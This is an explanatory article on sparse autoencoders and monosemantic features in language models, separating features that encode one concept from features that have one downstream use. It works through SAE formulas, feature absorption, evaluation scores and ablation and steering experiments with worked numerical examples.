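# Monosemantic features: encoding one concept versus having one downstream use

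## Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often break a network's internal state into components called features. They call a feature monosemantic when it stands for one concept. A concept here is any property of a text, or of what the text is about, that a person can describe, such as "past tense" or "France". Researchers usually look for such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns to rebuild the larger network's internal state from a few active entries of a long list. If each entry stood for one concept, a person could hope to understand a very large network piece by piece. But "stands for one concept" can mean either that the feature is active only on that concept or that the rest of the network uses it only as that concept.

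*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and that makes words to do with war more likely in the model's output. Someone who had seen only the activating sentences would label it "business competition" and would not expect the war vocabulary. Together, the activating sentences and the effect on the output suggest that the feature promotes "war" in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

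A feature can be described by which inputs activate it and by what changes when someone alters it. Sometimes the two match. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning that feature up made the model talk about the bridge, according to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). But the way these networks and SAEs work does not guarantee that the two will match.

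### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it computes a list of $d$ numbers called the activation vector. This vector is a point in a $d$-dimensional space called the activation space, and $d$ is in the thousands for a large model.

Current language models are mostly transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out normalisation steps:

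$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector added at layer 10 can affect the output in two ways. It can reach the unembedding directly and raise or lower particular logits. It can also change what the attention modules and MLPs compute from layer 11 onward. Researchers can estimate the direct effect with little compute by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the vector itself, a technique known as the logit lens. The indirect effects are harder to summarise because they depend on everything else in the stream.

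### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A direction in activation space is a vector of length one. Adding a multiple of it to an activation moves the activation in that direction, and its dot product with an activation measures how far the activation extends along it. Much interpretability research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions. In its best-known illustration, the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list nonlinear representations as counterexamples.

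The simplest directions to examine are single neurons. Each neuron is one coordinate axis of a layer where a nonlinear function acts on every coordinate separately. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron is active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

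The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

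Features packed together produce small false signals along each other's directions, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Neighbouring directions of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 registers as 0.31 along each neighbour. The network can filter out these signals with a threshold if few features are present at once. Superposition therefore works only for sparse features, meaning those that are rarely present.

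Superposition would make polysemantic neurons unavoidable, because there would be more features than neurons, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model's average loss (its prediction error) is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Polysemantic neurons have been observed, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis about their cause.

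### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that an activation vector really is a sum of a few directions from a long list. Recovering the list from a large sample of activations is a problem known as dictionary learning, and the SAE is an inexpensive approximate solution. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and computes an activation value $z_i$ for each feature $i$ in its dictionary:

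$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $e_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, and $b_i$ is a bias that sets a threshold. The SAE then rebuilds the activation from the features that are active:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over many activations,

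$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero on any one input. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two. Designers usually hold each $d_i$ at length one. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, without making anything sparser.

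A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. It has two dimensions and three features, every $b_i$ is −0.1, and the decoder offset is zero.

| Feature | Encoder vector $e_i$ | Decoder direction $d_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| France | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |
| past tense | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| computer code | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Suppose a sentence in the past tense about France has activation $x = (2.2, 1.6)$. The France feature gets $2.2 - 1.2 - 0.1 = 0.9$, and the past tense feature gets $2.0 - 0.1 = 1.9$. The computer code feature gets −2.3, which ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is $0.9\,(1, 0) + 1.9\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, 1.52)$, which misses $x$ by $(0.16, 0.08)$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is $0.032 + 0.56 = 0.592$.

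Setting the three biases to zero would give activation values of 1, 2 and 0 and a perfect reconstruction, but the loss would rise to 0.6. Because of the penalty, the loss is lower when the activation values are slightly too small, a distortion known as shrinkage. Newer designs avoid this. For example, a Top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values.

The table also shows why a feature needs two vectors. On a past-tense sentence that has nothing to do with France, the activation might be $(1.2, 1.6)$. If France used its decoder direction $(1, 0)$ as its encoder vector too, it would take the value 1.1 there, a false positive caused by the overlap between the two decoder directions. The −0.75 in its encoder vector cancels that overlap. The encoder vector has to distinguish a concept from its neighbours, and the decoder direction has to supply what the concept contributes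 to the activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) accordingly calls the encoder "discriminative" and the decoder "generative". Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as the pair of vectors, one that reads from the residual stream and one that writes into it, and point out that either may be interpretable without the other. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a paper on vision networks, reverses the terms, using "decoding directions" for the counterpart of an SAE's encoder weights and "encoding directions" for the counterpart of its decoder weights.

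Real dictionaries are far larger than this one. Bricken and colleagues focused on 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features missed up to 35% of it.

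Neither term of the loss measures anything that happens after the layer the SAE is trained on. Bricken and colleagues note that their training did not use the decoder directions' effects on the model's output, so those effects could later serve as a check. Training is still indirectly connected to them, because later layers compute on the same activations that the SAE learns to reconstruct, and a good reconstruction preserves the information those layers use. But the reconstruction term constrains only the sum of the features' contributions. The SAE divides that sum into features in whichever way is sparsest, and later layers may divide it differently.

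### Ablation and steering

Researchers find out what a feature does by changing its activation value while the model runs and comparing the result with an unaltered run. The difference in later layers or in the output is the feature's downstream effect.

Ablation sets the value to zero. Liu and Deng carry it out by subtracting the feature's contribution from the residual stream:

$$x' = x - z_i\, d_i$$

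In the miniature case, ablating France changes $(2.2, 1.6)$ to $(1.3, 1.6)$. When a feature is inactive on an input, $z_i$ is already zero and ablation changes nothing, so the method measures a feature's contribution only on inputs where it is active.

Steering sets or amplifies a feature's value to change the output, and it works on any input. Anthropic describes it as adding a constant in the feature's direction, so that $x' = x + s\, d_i$ for some strength $s$. A variant called clamping fixes the feature at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum and asked the model how to get to a nearby grocery store, the advice changed from walking to walking across the bridge. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) raise the feature's value inside the SAE and replace the original activation with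 the decoder's output. This also discards the reconstruction error, which is $(0.16, 0.08)$ in the example, so part of any observed change may come from the SAE's inaccuracy rather than the feature.

Strong steering may also produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use, in which case its effects are poor evidence of the feature's ordinary role. When Anthropic steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed roughly stable for steering factors between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range.

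The formulas show that a feature's encoder vector, its bias and the layers before it determine which inputs activate it. The effect of steering depends on the feature's decoder direction and the layers after it, not on the encoder vector. In ablation, the encoder determines only how much of the decoder direction to subtract.

Arad and colleagues found a feature in Google's model Gemma 2 that is strongly active on the word "primary". Mild steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat the word "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". The activating word and the promoted word differ, but this need not mean that the feature has two meanings. If it encodes "the current word is *primary*", then promoting "school" is a sensible way to use that information to predict the next word. A feature's proper effect is whatever its concept implies for the text that follows,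 which may not be a mention of the concept.

### Names for the two properties

A feature is representationally monosemantic if it encodes one concept, meaning that its activation depends on that concept alone. It is functionally monosemantic if it has one use, meaning that later computation treats it as a single concept or operation.

The literature has no settled names for these two properties. Arad and colleagues distinguish "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the text the model receives, from "output features", which have an understandable effect on the text it produces. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, sort explanations of features into "input-based" and "output-based". An essay from the safety organisation Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, separates features "of the activations", which help to explain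 the statistical structure of a layer, from features "of the model", which the model's own computations use. Other writers combine both requirements in one definition. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt the working hypothesis that a human-interpretable feature must reliably activate on a concept in the input and, when manipulated, change the corresponding concept in the output.

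These terms only partly match the two properties, because most of them don't require a feature to encode only one concept or have only one downstream use. Arad and colleagues, for example, identify an input feature by comparing the tokens on which it is most strongly active with the tokens that its decoder direction promotes. A feature can pass that test and still be weakly active on several unrelated concepts.

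## What it means for a feature to encode one concept

Representational monosemanticity is about when a feature is active. It holds only relative to a list of concepts $c_1, \dots, c_K$, a distribution of texts $D$, and a threshold $t$ above which the feature counts as active. Treat each concept as either present or absent at every token. Feature $i$ is representationally monosemantic if there is exactly one concept $c_k$ on the list for which

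$$P_D(z_i > t \mid c_1, \dots, c_K) = P_D(z_i > t \mid c_k)$$

and this probability is higher when $c_k$ is present than when it is absent. Someone who knows whether $c_k$ is present can then learn nothing more about the feature's activity from the rest of the list.

The definition compares cases with the same $c_k$ because concepts tend to occur together. A feature for France will often be active near mentions of wine. It still meets the definition if mentioning wine makes no difference to its activation, both among texts about France and among texts that aren't. If two concepts always occur together in $D$, we cannot tell from the data which of them the feature encodes.

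### The concept list, the corpus and the threshold

Suppose that a feature takes values above 5 on French place names and French food, and values between 0 and 5 on mentions of Belgium and on Arabic script. The verdict then depends on all three settings:

| Concept list | Corpus | Threshold | Activity depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Belgium, Arabic script | general | 5 | France |
| French places, French food, Belgium, Arabic script | general | 5 | French places, French food |
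| France, Belgium, Arabic script | general | 0 | France, Belgium, Arabic script |
| France, Belgium, Arabic script | French guidebooks | 0 | France |

Changing the list of concepts can also make a polysemantic feature monosemantic. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Inception v1 neuron that is active on cat faces and the fronts of cars. The researcher Nick Cammarata interprets it as a detector of one shape that cats and cars share. The neuron is polysemantic on a list that contains "cat" and "car", but it may be monosemantic on a list that contains the shape. Every feature would be monosemantic on some list, since a list could always include "whatever activates this feature". The definition can therefore rule out a feature only if someone fixes the list before looking at the feature.

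The corpus matters most for features that are rarely active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. In a corpus of ancient philosophy, it would appear to encode only Socrates. Zhang and colleagues found a real case in a feature associated with the letter "b". Their rule for describing the feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

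Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations per feature for relevance to the feature's proposed concept. Features became less specific as activation weakened, although weak activations often still fell on related concepts. This may be because activation strength represents the model's confidence that a concept is present. Raising the activation threshold makes a feature look more specific, but each weak activation still adds $z_i\, d_i$ to the SAE's reconstruction.

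### Precision, recall and decodability

"This feature encodes France" can mean that the feature is active only when France is present, that it is active whenever France is present, or that its value is enough to tell whether France is present. The first is a claim about precision, $P(c \mid z_i > t)$, the second about recall, $P(z_i > t \mid c)$, and the third about decodability.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 tokens start with S, and a feature is active on 60 of those and on no other tokens. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6. It does not fully decode the concept, because 40 of the 940 tokens where it is inactive also start with S. A second feature that takes the value 3 on every token starting with S and 1 on every other token decodes the concept perfectly. But if any value above zero counts as active, its precision is only 0.1, because it is active on every token.

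Being able to decode a concept from a feature also doesn't show that the feature encodes only that concept. If a feature takes the value 1 for France alone, 2 for the past tense alone, 3 for both and 0 for neither, its value determines exactly which of the two concepts are present. The feature is therefore fully polysemantic with respect to these two concepts.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

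High precision with low recall is common in practice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it with a concept that has an unambiguous answer, the first letter of a token. In one SAE for Gemma 2, they found a feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a smaller SAE has several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Each of the two is active only on L-tokens, judging by its strongest activations, yet each misses many of them. To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on $k$ features, added one more, and counted a split if the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

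Splitting does little harm to interpretation, because the features can be matched to a list of narrower concepts. Feature absorption is harder to fix. Another Gemma 2 SAE has a feature that seems to encode "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on the word "short". A feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its decoder direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component is about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

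The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE learns this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" each add a vector of length one to the activation, and that the two vectors are perpendicular. Representing the word "short" with two features, each at value 1, incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points along the sum of the two vectors can take the value $\sqrt{2}$ and produce the same reconstruction with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. This feature works for every occurrence of "short", because "short" never appears without "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an SAE trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the broader one became inactive wherever the narrower one was present.

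The absorbed feature keeps its precision but loses recall on a scattered set of words that no natural concept describes. It meets the definition above if the list contains only first letters, but not if the list also contains "the word is *short*". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have high precision and low recall, and those with many tended to have the reverse.

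### Concepts as sets of inputs

Zhang and colleagues formalize these distinctions by defining a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies and comparing that set with the inputs that activate a feature. A feature detects a concept if it activates on every input in the concept's set, giving a recall of 1. It separates the concept if the two sets match on the data, so that precision is also 1. It approximates the concept if the sets match within a small error across activation space, including regions that contain no data.

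Zhang and colleagues call an SAE feature a neuron, and in their framework monosemanticity requires that different concepts do not share one. If each concept has a single neuron, there must be at least as many neurons as concepts. Taken literally, the rule would disqualify every feature for a broad concept. A feature that is active on all tokens starting with "s" is also active on all tokens starting with "st", so the two concepts share it. Under their fuller, more lenient account, a neuron is polysemantic when it covers two non-overlapping concepts that people judge to be unrelated at the chosen level of detail.

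The framework also implies that some concepts cannot have a feature of their own. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can divide that concept's activations from all others. This is impossible when the activations of other concepts surround it. Features that are individually polysemantic can still be selective for such a concept as a group. In a two-dimensional example with artificial data, the best single feature reached an F1 of 0.405 on a surrounded concept, while requiring seven features to be active together raised the F1 to 0.887.

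Zhang and colleagues then examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 on the first-letter task. For each letter, they took the most narrowly active feature that still covered 70% of the letter's tokens. In only 5% of cases did the tokens that activated the feature roughly match those starting with the letter. The feature for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it encoded something like "b near the start". They also found that absorption need not follow a hierarchy. Most absorbing features were not narrower versions of the feature they replaced, and about half of the tokens they were active on did not start with the letter.

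### Reading and explaining activating examples

The simplest measure is to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and judge whether they share a concept. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) does this for images on a scale from 1 to 10. A grader looks at seven rows of highlighted regions and gives a 10 if every row fits one clear concept, or a 4 or 5 if only about half do. This method covers only a feature's strongest activations and misses inputs on which the feature should have been active but wasn't, so the "starts with S" feature could earn a 10.

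Automated scoring extends the idea to thousands of features. One language model, the explainer, reads strongly activating examples and writes a description. Another, the judge, is given only the description and predicts the feature's activity on new texts. The score is the accuracy of those predictions, and it can be meaningless if the new texts rarely activate the feature. If the Socrates and Los Angeles feature is active on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of 1,000 tokens will contain no activation about 90% of the time. On those samples, a judge given the incomplete description "Socrates" can get a perfect score by predicting "inactive" for every token.

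To avoid this, Zhang and Wang show the judge one input each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's range and ask it to rank them. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge succeeded on 61.8% of questions about the quarter of features with the largest share of total activation, and on 64.1% for the rest. This small gap persisted when they changed the explainer, the judge and the length of the explanations, which suggests that the features an analyst sees most often are slightly harder to describe than average.

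A high explanation score does not show that a feature encodes only one concept, because an explanation can accurately describe a polysemantic feature by listing its concepts, as in "mentions of Socrates or of Los Angeles."

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), a paper on image models, scores a feature without using descriptions or a separate list of concepts. For every pair of inputs that activate the feature, it divides the number of SAE features active on both inputs by the number active on either. The feature's score is the average over all pairs. The SAE's own dictionary is still, in effect, a concept list, because it determines which inputs count as similar.

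### Correlation and disentanglement scores

Where researchers have labels for a fixed list of concepts, they can compare features with the labels directly. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the best feature for each concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compute it in three steps. For each concept $c_j$, they find the feature $i(j)$ whose activation has the largest absolute correlation with the label on training data. They measure that feature's correlation $\rho$ with the label on test data, and then average over concepts:

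$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho\big(z_{i(j)}, c_j\big)$$

An intermediate correlation between a feature and a concept is hard to interpret because polysemantic and monosemantic features can have nearly the same correlation. A polysemantic feature whose value is the sum of two independent, equally common concepts has a correlation of 0.71 with each. A monosemantic feature that responds only to a concept present on 10% of inputs, but misses half of its occurrences, has a correlation of 0.69 with that concept.

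*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that the MCC can also be high when features don't encode single concepts. It approaches 1 when the concepts are strongly correlated, even if every feature mixes all of them. Random features scored 0.83 when there were half as many features as samples, because with that many features some will match the labels by chance. Choosing features on one dataset and scoring them on another, as Mueller and colleagues do, guards against chance matches but not against correlated concepts.

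The disentanglement score $D$ addresses the number of concepts per feature. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, start by training a classifier to predict each concept from all the features. $R_{ij}$ is the importance of feature $i$ for predicting concept $j$, scaled so that the importances for each concept sum to 1 over all features. The next step is to divide the feature's row by its sum, $P_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{ik}$. The score is then

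$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts $K$, and terms with $P_{ij} = 0$ count as zero. Here are three invented features with four concepts:

| Feature | Row of $R$ | Normalised row $P$ | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| selective | 0.36, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.69 |
| two concepts | 0.20, 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
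| unselective | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |

For the selective feature, the four terms are −0.068, −0.108, −0.067 and −0.067, which sum to −0.31. For the unselective feature, each term is $0.25 \log_4 0.25 = -0.25$, so the sum is −1. Some papers shorten the formula to $1 + \sum R \log R$, which is correct only if $R$ is the normalised row. With the raw values, the unselective feature would score 0.34 instead of 0.

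A dictionary's overall score is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by each feature's total importance. Applying the same formula to the columns of $R$, with the number of features as the base of the logarithm, gives completeness, which is high when a single feature is enough to predict a concept. Feature splitting lowers completeness but can leave disentanglement unchanged. Mueller and colleagues found this combination of high disentanglement and low completeness in SAE features that they later steered.

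$D$ also depends on the concept list. The two-concept feature scores 0.50 on a list of four concepts, but adding twelve concepts irrelevant to it raises its score to 0.75. The number of features affects $D$ too. Joshi and colleagues built representations in which every feature mixed several concepts, and $D$ rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per concept to about 0.80 with ten. A typical SAE test has thousands of features and a handful of labelled concepts, so a high $D$ is weaker evidence there than it looks.

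### Concept separability in SAEs and base models

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features with the neurons of the underlying models, Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-R1. It uses five labelled datasets covering parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories.

One study listed the 80 neurons or features with the highest mean activation for each concept. About 38% of the Gemma 2 neurons listed for any of four parts of speech were on all four lists, compared with about 18% of the features from an SAE with 16,000 features.

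Their main measure compares whole distributions of activation values. For each feature, they estimate the distribution $f_j$ of its values on inputs with each concept $c_j$, and average these distributions into a mixture $M$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the mixture minus the mean entropy of its parts:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(M) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} H(f_j)$$

The feature's separability is $\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD} / \log_2 K}$, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A feature that is active for only one concept receives a 1 by rule. The averages over all features for Gemma 2 were:

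| | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | Encyclopedia | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

SAE features were more separable on every dataset, and the larger SAE scored higher than the smaller one. But separability measures how well concepts can be decoded from a feature's values, so a feature that took values near 1 for sport, 2 for business, 3 for science and 4 for world news would get the maximum score of 1 even though it responds to all four topics. The rule for features active on a single concept may also favour large SAEs, because their rarely active features have fewer chances to activate under a second label in a small dataset.

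In a separate experiment, Fereidouni and colleagues suppressed activations typical of a target concept and measured how much more accuracy fell on that concept than on the others. With their own suppression method, the difference on news topics was 0.35 in the base model and 0.60 in the larger SAE. Across models and datasets, this difference correlated with average separability at 0.77 for methods that suppress activations partially. However, each data point describes a whole layer, and the points include both base models and SAEs, so the correlation may largely reflect the gap between the two groups. It does not show that a separable feature has a single use.

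The separability score, the explanation scores, the MCC and $D$ are all computed from activation values and information about the inputs, without altering a feature and observing the result. Chanin and colleagues come closest to doing that, because their rate of absorption counts a case only if ablating the absorbing feature harms the model's spelling, but they use this test to find gaps in another feature's recall. The other scores don't depend on the decoder direction. If the France feature with encoder vector $(1, -0.75)$ had the decoder direction $(0, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, it would be active on the same inputs and receive the same scores, but steering it would push the model's activations in a perpendicular direction.

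## What it means for a feature to have one downstream use

Functional monosemanticity concerns how later layers use the vector $z_i\, d_i$ that a feature adds to the residual stream. The vector always points in the same direction, but its effect on the output can vary between texts. "One use" therefore needs a definition other than "one effect on the output", and there are several candidates.

### From a fixed subtraction to a change in the logits

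Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, follow the removal of a feature through to the output. For a context $c$, meaning a text and a token position in it, they run the later layers twice. One run starts from the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the other starts from the same reconstruction without feature $i$. The change in the logits is

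$$\Delta_i(c) = W_U\big[\,r_c(\hat{x} - z_i\, d_i) - r_c(\hat{x})\,\big]$$

Here $r_c$ is all the later layers and the final normalisation, with the rest of the text unchanged, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Because both runs start from $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction error does not affect the comparison. A negative entry in $\Delta_i(c)$ means that removing the feature lowered that token's logit, so the feature had been raising it.

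For a small change, calculus gives an approximation:

$$\Delta_i(c) \approx -z_i\, W_U\, J_c\, d_i$$

$J_c$ is the matrix of derivatives of $r_c$ at $\hat{x}$. It describes how much each coordinate at the end of the model moves when each coordinate at the SAE's layer moves. The decoder direction and the unembedding are the same in every context, and $z_i$ affects only the size of the change, so any variation in the change's direction must come from $J_c$. $J_c$ would be constant if the later layers were linear, but they are nonlinear for three reasons.

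Normalisation divides the vector by its overall size, so removing the feature has about half the effect if the rest of the residual stream is twice as large. Removing the feature also changes the overall size, which slightly rescales every other contribution.

Attention modules compare the vector at one position with those at earlier positions to determine how much information to bring over from each. Removing a feature can change that comparison, in which case the effect of the removal depends on what the earlier positions contain.

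MLPs apply a nonlinear function, so their response to one feature can depend on whether another is present. Suppose a neuron in a later MLP has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(f + q - 1)$, where $f$ is 1 if the France feature is active and $q$ is 1 if the text contains a question about a capital city. The neuron raises the logit of "Paris". In a question about the French capital, removing the France feature lowers the neuron's activation from 1 to 0. In a text about France without such a question, the activation is 0 with or without the feature. If a second neuron similarly raises the logit of "French" for questions about language, removing the France feature lowers the logit of "Paris" in one prompt and "French" in another.

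A feature at an early layer has more of these steps ahead of it. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that ablating features tied to a single token lowered the logits of those tokens in all eight combinations of model and SAE, but the total downstream disruption was 4 to 16 times as large for early layers as for late ones. A larger effect is not necessarily more variable, but the logit lens skips the later layers, so it is likely to be a poorer guide to what an early feature does.

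### Four definitions of a single use

The strictest definition requires the same output direction in every context. There must be a fixed vector $u_i$ such that

$$\Delta_i(c) = -a(c)\, u_i, \qquad a(c) > 0$$

Only the strength $a(c)$ may vary. Such a feature would be ideal for steering, because amplifying it would push the output the same way in any text. The France feature above doesn't meet this condition, because its effects on "Paris" and "French" are perpendicular. Hoang and colleagues found that few features in three SAEs for Gemma 2 come close to meeting it.

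Under a second definition, a feature has one downstream use if removing it changes only one concept in the output. The removal may affect different tokens in different contexts, as long as those tokens all depend on the same concept and outputs that depend on other concepts don't change. The France feature meets this definition if "Paris" and "French" both count as belonging to France. A feature's selectivity is the extent to which its downstream effect falls on its own concept rather than on others. Like representational monosemanticity, this definition requires a list of concepts, but it also requires a way to measure each concept in the output.

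A third definition requires the same operation, even if the outputs have nothing in common. One of the tasks that Hoang and colleagues use is a string of random words in which a short sequence appears, followed by a target word, and then appears again. The model has to repeat the target word. A feature that supports this copying raises "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Similarly, a feature that supports translation into German might raise "Apfel" after "apple" and "Stuhl" after "chair". If $v(c)$ is the word that the context calls for, and $u_v$ is the output direction that raises word $v$, the effect of removal is roughly

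$$\Delta_i(c) \approx -a(c)\, u_{v(c)}$$

The direction changes with every prompt, but the rule for finding it stays the same. Hoang and colleagues borrow terms from programming, calling such features "pointer-like" and those tied to stable information, such as a fact about Paris, "value-like".

The most permissive definition requires every later component that reads the feature to use it as the same variable, though the components may do quite different things with it. For example, if a feature is active on plural nouns, one attention head might use it to choose "are" over "is", while another might use it to link "they" to the doctors rather than the patient. The second use affects who the text is about as well as its grammar, but both heads use the feature as grammatical number. Researchers can test for this with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the one it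 takes on another input.

Here is how four invented features fare:

| Effect of the feature | Same direction | One concept | One operation | One variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises "Paris" and "verdict" together in every context | yes | no | no | no |
| raises "Paris" or "French", depending on the question | no | yes | yes | yes |
| raises "apple" or "car", depending on the word to copy | no | no | yes | yes |
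| signals a plural noun, for verb forms and for "they" | no | no | no | yes |

The first row shows that a perfectly stable direction doesn't guarantee a single concept. The feature's effect never varies, but half of it relates to France and half to law. Each token's row of the unembedding is applied to the residual stream separately, so the feature counts as evidence of France for "Paris" and of legal text for "verdict".

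Whether a feature has one downstream use, like whether it encodes one concept, depends on the list of allowed concepts, operations and variables. If the list included "France or law", the first feature would count as having one downstream use.

### Several uses or several consequences

A feature for France can have one downstream use and still raise the probability of "Paris", "French" and "euro", because a model that used it only to represent France would need it to predict the country's capital, language and currency. These are all consequences of one concept. If the feature also raised the probability of "verdict" in texts unrelated to France, it would have a second use. Counting the affected tokens doesn't distinguish these cases, because one concept may have hundreds of consequences.

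One way to tell the two apart is to compare the effects of changing the feature with the effects of changing the text. If someone rewrites a passage about France to be about Japan, the right answers to questions about the capital, language and currency change, while the verb tense and tone stay the same. If changing the feature has an effect that rewriting the text does not, that suggests the feature has another use or the intervention caused damage.

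Replacing a feature is more informative than removing it, because if the feature encodes a concept, we can predict how each answer should change. If the later layers use the feature as "the country is France", swapping in the corresponding feature for Japan should change the answers to "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "yen". Swapping in the one for Germany should give "Berlin" and "German" but leave "euro" unchanged. If the capital changes to Tokyo but the currency remains the euro, the feature doesn't necessarily have a separate use for capitals, because the model may be getting the currency from another feature.

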